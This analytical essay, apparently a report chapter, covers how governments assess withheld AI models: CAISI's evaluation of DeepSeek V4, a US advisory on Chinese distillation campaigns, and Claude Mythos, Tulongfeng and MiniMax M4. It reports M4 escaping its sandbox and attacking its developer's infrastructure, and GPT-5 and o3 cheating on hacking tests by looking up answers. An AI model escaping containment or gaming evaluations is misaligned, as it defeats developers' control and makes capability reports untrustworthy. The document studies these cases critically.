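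Some of V4's largest deficits were on tests that DeepSeek could not easily have prepared for. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions come from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen. Private tests are often a better measure of ability because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. But until CAISI publishes the detailed description it has promised, outsiders have to take its word for what PortBench measures.

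The weighting is open to more serious criticism, because CAISI weights five subjects equally even though hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. V4's hacking score, which CAISI estimated from a sample of the tasks, therefore carries a fifth of the overall weight. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and came close to it in science. A government worried about cyberattacks should look mainly at the hacking result, because the single figure of eight months can mislead by combining V4's weakness in hacking with its strength in mathematics.

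### What a test can rule out

A test normally gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If V4 fails to break into a practice system, it may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, unsuitable tools or too little time. Clark argued that current models all "under-perform by default", since small changes in how people use them nearly always improve the results. CAISI used a standard software harness for its longer tasks and capped the amount of text each model could process. It noted that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices.

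The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at some exploit 2% of the time has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who lets it try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Because V4's weights are public, an attacker can also train it further on hacking material, which may make it better at hacking than the version CAISI tested.

A model's failure on a test is less reassuring when the testing is weak. In the earlier example, a failure lowered the probability of a dangerous model from 10% to about 1%, assuming that a capable model passes 90% of the time. If weak testing means that a capable model passes only half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 5%.

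The lower bound holds only if the model did the task without cheating. In its logs, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by searching the internet for published answers, one such case for OpenAI's o3 and none for the DeepSeek models it examined. CAISI put successful cheating at 0.3% of Cybench logs, which is far too little to explain a gap of 34 points, but it described the figure as a minimum.

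The tasks must also resemble the danger being assessed. Most hacking benchmarks use puzzles with a hidden answer, which are easier to score than an attack on real software. CAISI's later assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closer to a real attack by including a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete exploit. But that test supplies the flaw, so it does not measure whether the model could find it on its own.

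V4's results suggest a minimum for an unreleased successor, because DeepSeek could build a model at least that good by April 2026 and presumably still can. If DeepSeek improves as fast as the American frontier did, at 57 points a month, a private model three months ahead of V4 would have a rating of about 970, slightly below Opus 4.6. It might do better if DeepSeek has also found many more chips. But the three-month lead and the rate of improvement are both assumptions, and this estimate is subject to the uncertainty about DeepSeek's hardware that testing V4 directly had avoided.

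Test results also go out of date quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. DeepSeek's V4, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested at the time, solved about a third of CAISI's hacking tasks. Five months later, Zhipu's newest model proved able to build complete exploits.

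## The US advisory on Chinese copying of American models, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and the FBI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), is based on behavioural evidence: the accounts the companies opened, the requests they sent and the routes they used to disguise those requests.

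### What the agencies alleged

The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique but objected to the scale and methods the six companies used. They said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and had made distillation the core of their model development. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that one of the six, Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

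| Company | Period | American models | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 listed, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | reasoning, use of software tools, legal and creative writing, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | from mid-2025 | 18 listed, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | software engineering and customer service, for Qwen |
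| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models, three Gemini models | reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | four Claude models, five versions of GPT-5 | coding and use of software tools, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |

Some requests went directly to the American companies or through cloud providers. Others went through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers who offer access to American models at a fraction of the official price. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers. When a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another.

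The agencies listed signs of such traffic: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and thousands or millions of queries on a single topic. DeepSeek asked models to narrate their reasoning step by step. Providers try to prevent this because a student model can learn the method from the reasoning as well as the answer. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. It also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

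The agencies claimed much less about the role of the Chinese state, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the American scale "likely" means 55% to 80%, and awareness is a modest allegation. American companies made their accusations public in February 2026, and any official in Beijing who followed the news would have known of them from then on, so the judgment is informative only about the period before that. SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction and had inferred the awareness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* made the stronger claim that China's leaders had tacitly encouraged the copying but not directed it.

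### Dates that do not fit

The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled can't be right as written. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled all twelve between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only the older GPT models on the list existed. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as the updated R1 and V3.1, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they gave.

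Moonshot's list has two smaller oddities. It includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have learned from without a false account. It also names one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and as "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for it. CyberScoop repeated the total of 18.

These slips don't undermine the central charge that the companies copied a great deal. But they suggest that somebody compiled the lists from logs or company reports without checking them against release dates, and they are a reason to put less trust in the more specific claims about which Chinese model copied which American one. Some of the detail is the least reliable part of the advisory, although readers tend to treat detail as a sign of good evidence.

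### What account records can establish

A company that sells access to a model can record the account, payment method, network address, time, question and answer for each request. Its analysts can then count requests, see what the customer asked about, and link accounts that share a bank card or send the same prompts. The best public example is Anthropic's accusation of February 2026. The company reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. Particle News' *Anthropic alleges DeepSeek Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran 24000 fake accounts* attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

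Unauthorised distillation is harder to attribute than to count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, compared the search for it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", in an Associated Press report carried by WYSU (2026). As an example with invented rates, suppose that one account in a thousand is distilling, and that a detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 guilty ones and 9,990 innocent ones, so 8% of the flagged accounts would be guilty. Analysts can do much better by looking for clusters, because innocent customers rarely share payment details with hundreds of other accounts. But large businesses and researchers who run benchmarks also send huge numbers of similar questions, and a transfer station mixes an AI laboratory's traffic with that of ordinary Chinese users of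 Claude.

Even if analysts know exactly who asked a question, the American company's records end when the answer leaves its servers. Analysts have to infer from the pattern of the questions that the customer used the answers for training. A developer may want the answers for something else. The agencies themselves say MiniMax also used Claude Code for everyday programming.

It is harder still to work out how much the copying contributed. If "billions" of tokens means about 5 billion, the copied text would equal about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek reported training V3. The agencies' claim that copied material is the core can still be right despite this small share, because developers use such material mostly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of well-chosen text can change a model's behaviour considerably. To measure the effect, somebody would have to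 train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. The Chinese companies could do this, but an American company with a list of suspicious accounts could not.

The same arithmetic applies to DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, which the NSA, CISA and FBI called misleading because it left out the true cost of the copied data. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 5 billion tokens would cost $75,000, just over 1% of DeepSeek's figure. The objection makes sense only if "true cost" means the research that American companies paid for and DeepSeek did not. That is a fair point about who paid, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how many chips the V3 run needed. The AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) had already lost this distinction, presenting the agencies' complaint as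 a finding that DeepSeek's claim about computing power was false.

### Whether copying points to a hidden model

Observers disagree about what heavy copying indicates about a company's strength. CNAS (2026) argued in June that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. It noted that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. On this view, copying is part of a serious effort that could soon need less outside help. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, was more dismissive. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting the copying.

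Whether copying supports a warning depends on which hidden model the warning is about. Suppose the warning is that a Chinese company secretly has a model stronger than any American one. Such a company would have little to learn from Claude or GPT. It might still copy to fill gaps in specialised subjects, track its rivals or avoid suspicion, but it would generally copy less. If 30% of companies with such a model would copy heavily, and 80% of companies without one would, the likelihood ratio is 0.375, which lowers a prior of 10% to 4%. The numbers are again invented, but any plausible ones will give a ratio below 1, so an official who hears about massive copying should become somewhat less worried about a secret Chinese lead.

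A weaker claim is that the company has a better model than the ones it has published. Copying fits this claim well, since answers collected today go into a model that the public may not see for months. But nearly every active developer is training a successor, whether it copies or not. If the probability of seeing evidence of copying is 80% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, that evidence raises a prior of 70% only to 76%.

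The timing of the copying might be better evidence of a company's own capabilities than its volume. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that it expected the model to have something its own models lacked. But the agencies described routing software that chooses models and providers automatically, and such software might move to the newest model by default. An apparent sudden stop would be just as hard to interpret, because the company might have surpassed the American models, lost access to them, or found a better way to hide its copying.

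American providers may also make Chinese developers' future behaviour harder to interpret. The agencies advised providers to alter their answers subtly for suspected copiers, for example by reducing the depth of the reasoning, without telling the account holder. If this works, Chinese developers will train on worse material or go elsewhere, and governments will learn little from a fall in traffic to American models about what those developers have in their laboratories.

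Some hidden models would leave no trace in American records. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reported that Chinese institutions use or propose to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. A military institute could distil a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers without sending any requests to an American company. The resulting model might be dangerous because of the data and the systems it was connected to, even if it was well behind the frontier.

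Zhipu's case shows that the traffic is weak evidence of a model's ability. The agencies alleged that the company had copied billions of tokens by mid-2026, but the comparison with Mythos in September came from an American developer's assessment of the finished model. Similarly, CAISI had estimated DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag by testing the model.

### China's denial and counter-charge

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and said that China's AI had developed through technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The Chinese embassy had called similar White House charges in April "baseless", GMA Network reported. A government would deny such charges whether or not they were true, so a denial is almost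 no evidence either way.

The companies' reaction is slightly more informative. The Next Web noted that neither the ministry nor, as far as is publicly known, any of the six companies had answered the specific allegations. DeepSeek could have embarrassed the agencies by pointing out that GPT-5 appeared seven months after R1, and an innocent company would have had some reason to do so. But a Chinese company may prefer to leave disputes with Washington to Beijing, and President Trump and President Xi were due to discuss AI later that month, so the companies' silence is only weak evidence against them.

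On 27 July, before the advisory appeared, China's commerce ministry said it understood that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). This is quite plausible, since American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models and can collect as many answers from them as they like. But they would not need 24,000 false accounts to do it, so the charge differs from the agencies' complaint, which is mainly about how the Chinese companies got access. The Next Web considered this distinction real but narrower than the advisory implied, given how many lawsuits American laboratories face over training material they did not license.

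### Who supplied the evidence and who gains from it

For months before the government made detailed accusations, American AI companies had accused Chinese competitors of copying American models. In February OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil leading models, and Anthropic published its figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lawfare noted that Google had cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the government's investigation.

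Both companies stand to gain if the government acts, because barring a Chinese model from government work creates an opening for an American supplier. Chinese open-weight models have cost less than American ones for two years, and The Next Web wrote that an advisory attributing this advantage to theft has commercial effects whether or not the intelligence is sound.

The American companies' interest in restrictions weakens their accusation as evidence, but it doesn't make the accusation false. A company that profits from restrictions is more likely to interpret a doubtful cluster of accounts as a Chinese laboratory. This raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the company would make the accusation if it were false. The accusation still has some value as evidence, particularly if the company hands over the underlying records. The American companies hold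 most of those records, so a government that ignored interested witnesses would have almost no witnesses. Anthropic also had to admit that its defences had let in thousands of false accounts, which a company would normally be reluctant to tell its customers.

Nobody has challenged these records in court. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would have given the Chinese companies a chance to demand the logs and dispute the attribution.

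Other American companies have the opposite interest. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and in August Meta released a model that it had openly trained with distillation. But the signatories argued about which rules to adopt and did not claim that the 24,000 accounts were innocent. Since they had a motive to dispute the accusation, their silence is some evidence for it.

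### How shared intelligence could return as confirmation

On 8 December 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was giving "some top-secret intelligence and analysis" about China's AI work to leading American AI companies. The newspaper said this appears to break with a long-standing policy against passing foreign trade secrets to private companies for competitive advantage, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The CIA has set up a new unit to share the intelligence, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026). The companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though the *Post* could not independently establish which of them take part or how much they learn. The CIA declined to comment. China objected to the reported arrangement,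 according to The News International's *China breaks silence on report of CIA help for US AI firms* (2026).

There are good reasons for such briefings. One provider sees only its own traffic, and a laboratory that spreads its requests over four American companies may look harmless to each of them. The agencies had recommended exactly this kind of sharing in September. Still, when the same companies both supply intelligence and receive it, their reports can turn into circular reporting without anyone lying:

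1. An American AI company finds suspicious accounts and tells the FBI that they probably belong to a certain Chinese laboratory.
2. An intelligence agency includes this in a secret assessment and conceals the company's identity, as agencies do to protect sources.
3. Officials brief a second American company, whose analysts search their own logs for the same laboratory and find some accounts that might fit.
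4. The second company reports its finding, and the agency files it as independent confirmation.
5. A congressional committee consults the agency and both companies and counts three sources.

If the first report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the claim starts at a probability of 20%, the report raises it to 50%. An official who treats all three reports as independent and equally strong would arrive at 94%. But if the second company's search has a ratio of only 1.5 and the agency's assessment adds no evidence, the correct figure is 60%. The error would be worse for a claim about a secret model than for one about copying, because the second company can check its own logs for copying, but it cannot look inside a Chinese laboratory and could only repeat what it had heard. Before the Iraq war, American analysts similarly relied on reports that traced back to one informant, code-named Curveball.

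No public evidence shows that this has happened with Chinese AI. The *Post*'s report came three months after the advisory, and nothing in the accounts of it establishes that briefings had shaped what the companies told the government earlier. The advisory also describes behaviour across several competing providers, which no single company could have seen in its own logs, so the agencies probably combined several sets of records or had their own sources. But by February, Anthropic had shared its findings with American authorities and other AI companies. After that, agreement between two companies was weaker confirmation than if each had reached its conclusion independently.

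### From the advisory to the House report

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China listed the advisory as a source for their joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Their other sources included classified briefings, closed-door meetings with federal agencies and consultations with leading AI developers. Those developers presumably include some of the companies that had given the government evidence of copying.

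The committees stated the conclusions more strongly than the agencies had. Their third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The agencies had called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but as explained above, account records can't show what share of a model's ability came from it. Claims about the Chinese government's role changed even more. In February Anthropic said it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government. In September the agencies wrote that the government was likely aware. In November the two committee chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", which presents the state as doing the copying and drops the word "likely".

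The chairmen's classified briefings may have given them grounds to conclude that Beijing ordered or organised the copying. The report has a public annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another on state support for AI developers. State money and military contacts are evidence of a relationship between Beijing and the companies, but a reader would need further evidence to reach that conclusion.

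The committees made 12 recommendations (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They include an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Most of these would make sense even if the claims about copying were exaggerated, because a model that anyone can download may be insecure or dangerous however its developer trained it.

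The committees named no secret model in public. Their classified annex might describe one, or it might contain intercepted messages about the copying, or only the same account records with the companies' names added. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the annex's existence should hardly change their estimate of whether such a model exists. An official who is allowed to read the annex can make a better estimate by asking, for each report it cites, who made the original observation and whether anyone had told them what to look for.

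## Models announced but withheld: Claude Mythos, 360's Tulongfeng and MiniMax M4

When a foreign developer announces a model but withholds it, governments know the model exists but must decide how much of the developer's description to believe. In three cases from 2026, outsiders had very different opportunities to check the developer's claims. Anthropic let selected organisations run Claude Mythos. The Chinese security company 360 gave totals for its Tulongfeng system. MiniMax published publicly verifiable results from an internal model, then released its M4 model with some abilities restricted.

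### Claude Mythos seen from Beijing

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had uncovered serious software flaws by the "thousands", including some in browsers and operating systems, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could strengthen their defences. The programme excluded China.

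UK AISI also tested the model, and in April Mythos Preview became the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* mentioned another assessment in which Mythos wrote working exploit code at the first attempt more than 83% of the time. The percentage is hard to interpret because the article did not describe the targets or give the number of attempts.

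In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model for the general public. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable once new safeguards were in place. In early July, only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

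Chinese officials therefore had to judge Mythos much as American officials judge a hidden Chinese model. Two people familiar with the discussions in Beijing told Reuters that the authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit flaws and that Washington could use it against China. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials resented being denied even ordinary use. They were drafting possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first.

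Beijing had fairly good evidence of the model's capability. Anthropic had an interest in impressing customers, but any of the 40 organisations using the model could have told journalists it was disappointing. A Chinese analyst might discount a British government test because Britain is an American ally, but would find it much harder to explain why so many separate users had stayed silent.

The American government's conduct was more ambiguous. Washington would be unlikely to interrupt an American company's business over a model it thought harmless. But the same administration had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the company was fighting the ban in court, so an analyst in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether that dispute was partly behind the June order.

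Chinese officials could also draw inferences from weaker Claude models. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Martin noted that, according to Anthropic, two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If students could do this with a model they could access, a stronger model in American hands could probably do more.

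There was much less evidence about how Washington would use Mythos. The June order showed that the American government could restrict the model, and the ban on federal use suggested that the government had poor relations with the developer. Neither showed whether an American intelligence agency was using Mythos to attack Chinese networks. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned only about abilities, writing that "some countries and organizations" could rapidly find flaws and complete complex hacking tasks. Martin reported that by mid-September vulnerability reports had reached record levels, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

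American worries about hidden Chinese models tend to rest mostly on guesses about what the models can do, though Beijing's legal power over Chinese companies is well known. By contrast, outsiders had tested Mythos's abilities, but Chinese officials had to guess at the intentions behind it.

### 360's claim for Tulongfeng

On 24 June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented two AI security tools at a conference in Beijing, one of which automates defence. He called the other, Tulongfeng, "China's version of Mythos" and said it had "Mythos-equivalent capabilities". 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 software vulnerabilities, 105 of which Chinese authorities had confirmed. AsiaOne reported that Reuters could not independently verify these claims.

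Zhou conceded that Chinese models still had "a 20 per cent-30 per cent gap in base capability", without explaining what the percentage measured, and he did not say that 360 had a model as good as Mythos. 360 had instead combined models with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. He compared the American approach to cultivating a genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team.

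This is a plausible way to build a dangerous system from an ordinary model. Software around the model can divide a program into small pieces, try thousands of possible attacks and discard those that fail. A government that tested only the underlying model could therefore underestimate what 360 had. The concession is weaker evidence of candour than it first appears, because a security company that relies on its tools and experience has a commercial reason to tell customers that the model isn't everything.

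360 had several reasons to exaggerate. It is a major supplier to the Chinese government and to businesses, and Zhou claimed that only his company had made this approach work. Shen reported that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted a Chinese equivalent for deterrence. Zhou, who belongs to China's top political advisory body, was arguing that the country urgently needed one. A deterrent works only if rivals believe in it, which gave 360 another motive to overstate Tulongfeng's strength.

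If a company in 360's position would make such an announcement 90% of the time when its system rivalled Mythos and 60% of the time when it did not, the announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That would raise a prior of 10% to only 14%.

The vulnerability count is less informative than its precision suggests. Only 3% of the flaws are confirmed. The other 97% may be real flaws that nobody has reviewed yet, duplicates, trivial faults or mistakes. Even 3,432 serious flaws would be hard to compare with Anthropic's "thousands" without knowing how much software each system had searched, at what cost and with how much human help. Nor does a large number of discoveries establish that a system matches Mythos overall. According to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), Zhipu said in August that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 flaws in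 269 software projects, about nine per project. The model beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, but did worse than the Anthropic model on other hacking tests.

Independent testers could settle much of this by giving Tulongfeng and Mythos the same unfamiliar software, the same budget and no human help. Running 360's base model without its tools would also show how much the tools contribute. To make its count more credible without revealing flaws too early, 360 could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each report, then publish the report itself once the flaw is fixed, so that anyone could check that the two match.

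### What MiniMax let outsiders check

MiniMax published much better evidence two weeks before it launched M4. On 20 November 2026 it described the work of an "internal-only research model" on cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption. It released papers and code with the results, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). Outsiders could therefore run the model's attacks without access to the model.

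The model worked on a set of targets that included 135 publicly reviewed cryptographic schemes with no known practical attack, and MiniMax reported breaking several of them. Many of the targets came from competitions in which NIST, the American standards agency, invited cryptographers to submit designs and try to break each other's. One of the broken schemes was Waterfall-256, a hash function, which turns any message into a 256-bit fingerprint. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint. A blind search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 × 10³⁸. MiniMax's attack found collisions in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core.

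A sceptic can check such a result by running both messages through the hash function and comparing the fingerprints. If they match, the design has a real flaw. The model also attacked ROLLO-I-128, an encryption scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The attack recovers an equivalent secret key from the public key in about six seconds, and anyone can test whether that key works. MiniMax also reported solving dozens of open problems from public cryptographic challenges. These solutions are particularly useful evidence because other people had set the problems in advance.

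Running the code shows that the attacks work, but not whether the model found them on its own. MiniMax's researchers may have chosen promising targets, abandoned failed runs or supplied some of the ideas. The company said that the model had broken Waterfall in a blind run and that its reasoning traces showed independent work. Outsiders would need the complete logs or a chance to test the model on new problems to confirm this. Still, producing so many new breaks at once is difficult, so the results are strong evidence that MiniMax had either a very capable model or an exceptional team of cryptographers.

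These attacks do not expose ordinary bank or government traffic, because NIST did not adopt Waterfall, ROLLO or the other broken candidates as standards. The results matter mainly as a sign of what the model could do against other targets.

### The restricted abilities of M4

MiniMax introduced M4 in early December as the most intelligent model it had trained. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026) reported that MiniMax placed M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models but acknowledged that it was well behind the best foreign ones.

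MiniMax said that during testing and training, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes and had found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It said the model had also combined several flaws to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a model, and to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its systems. It restricted some abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to "a limited set of compliant domestic research institutions", according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

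MiniMax was describing M4's behaviour during evaluations and training, but Antipov's headline described M4 as an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers, which could suggest a spontaneous rebellion. Without the instructions and logs, outsiders can't tell whether M4 left its sandbox while pursuing an unrelated task or because the exercise called for it to attack. Either would indicate skill, but only leaving during an unrelated task would suggest that the model is hard to control.

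The November results make the cryptographic part of the story more believable. The internal model may have been an early M4, since MiniMax reported similar work for both. The attack on MiniMax's infrastructure is harder to confirm because the company owns the machines and the records. MiniMax admitted that its own defences had failed, which is awkward for a business that asks customers to trust it with their data, but the admission also makes the model look powerful.

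Testing the public M4 will reveal little about the restricted version. A low hacking score could mean that MiniMax removed the abilities or that it had exaggerated them. A high score would be more informative, since it would show that the abilities existed and that the restrictions were weak.

M4 also makes hidden computing power harder to estimate. MiniMax designed it to run well on Chinese processors, including Huawei's 950DT, which has 13% of the computing power of Nvidia's GB300 and half its fast memory. The company moved most of the model's working memory to cheaper storage and claimed three times the throughput of a rival model running on the Nvidia chip. Antipov rightly noted that the comparison holds only for those models and settings. But chips that run a model efficiently also help to train it, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the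 results, requires it to generate enormous amounts of text. Analysts who count only smuggled Nvidia chips will miss some of this capacity.

### Why a developer might withhold a model

Danger is only one reason to withhold a model. A developer may also want to charge for access, obey a government order, attract attention or hide that the product isn't ready. These motives often occur together, but they lead to different behaviour.

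| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right | What MiniMax did with M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The developer restricts the risky abilities, repairs its own systems, warns owners of flawed software and admits independent testers | Restricted some abilities and strengthened its systems |
| Profit | The developer sells the same abilities to anyone who pays | Reserved them for selected institutions |
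| State orders | Several developers change course together, and foreigners lose access first | Chose only domestic institutions, while other Chinese companies announced limits at about the same time |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims accompany a launch, but few people can check them | Made such claims at the launch, after publishing code for related results |
| Unfinished product | Dates slip, trusted partners get nothing either, and later scores disappoint | Released the rest of the model |

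Danger and state influence explain the withholding of M4 better than an unfinished product does. Safety would be the better explanation if MiniMax warned the owners of the flawed software, including foreign ones, and later gave foreign testers access. The government's wishes would probably matter more if MiniMax offered the model's full abilities to a Chinese military institute while refusing every foreign request. Price lists and contracts would help show whether profit was also a motive.

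Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, two months before the American government's order, so the order can't explain the original decision. Anthropic gained publicity and could charge its chosen customers, but it also gave defenders a head start, as a company worried about danger would.

MiniMax had withheld weights before, apparently for commercial reasons. VentureBeat described its M2.7 model as proprietary at launch, and MiniMax published the weights in April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). An analyst who treated the initial secrecy as a sign of danger would have been wrong. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Zhipu, by contrast, delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. The September assessment of Zhipu's newest model gave this stated reason some support.

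How much an analyst can learn from a developer's decision to withhold a model depends on the reason for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% prior probability of having a dangerous hacking ability. If the developer withholds 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 9, and news that it has withheld the model raises the probability to 50%. A government order that also held back harmless models would push the ratio towards 1, much as new rules on open-weight models did in the earlier example of a delayed release.

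### Chinese limits on release and access

During 2026 Beijing moved towards controlling which models could leave the country. In June and early July the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The limits could cover both closed and open models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times and based on three anonymous sources. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The scope was undecided, and the limits might never take effect.

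A harsher law on leaks would make it easier to keep a model secret. It would also make silence weaker evidence of a secret model, because employees with nothing dangerous to reveal would stop talking too.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their list of banned or restricted exports, and companies would have to register before exporting them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster for the large-model thresholds, which are training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. Agents built mainly for defence or core government work would face a ban.

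M4 exceeds the limit on parameters but probably not the one on compute. Its reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its initial training. Even with that included, the formula applied earlier to DeepSeek's V3 implies that M4 would have needed about 210 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, fourteen times what DeepSeek reported for V3. A regulator could therefore restrict a model simply because it is large, so foreign analysts should not take such a restriction as proof of unusual ability.

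The draft controls would not cover access sold over the internet, so companies could still let foreigners pay to use a restricted model. This would encourage companies to withhold a model's weights while continuing to sell its answers. Foreign testers could then measure what the model does through the developer's servers, but they could not retrain it or be sure that the developer was giving everyone the same version.

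According to the state-affiliated post, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified the claim. If it is true and applies to M4, a simple export ban cannot explain MiniMax's restrictions, although officials may have made informal requests.

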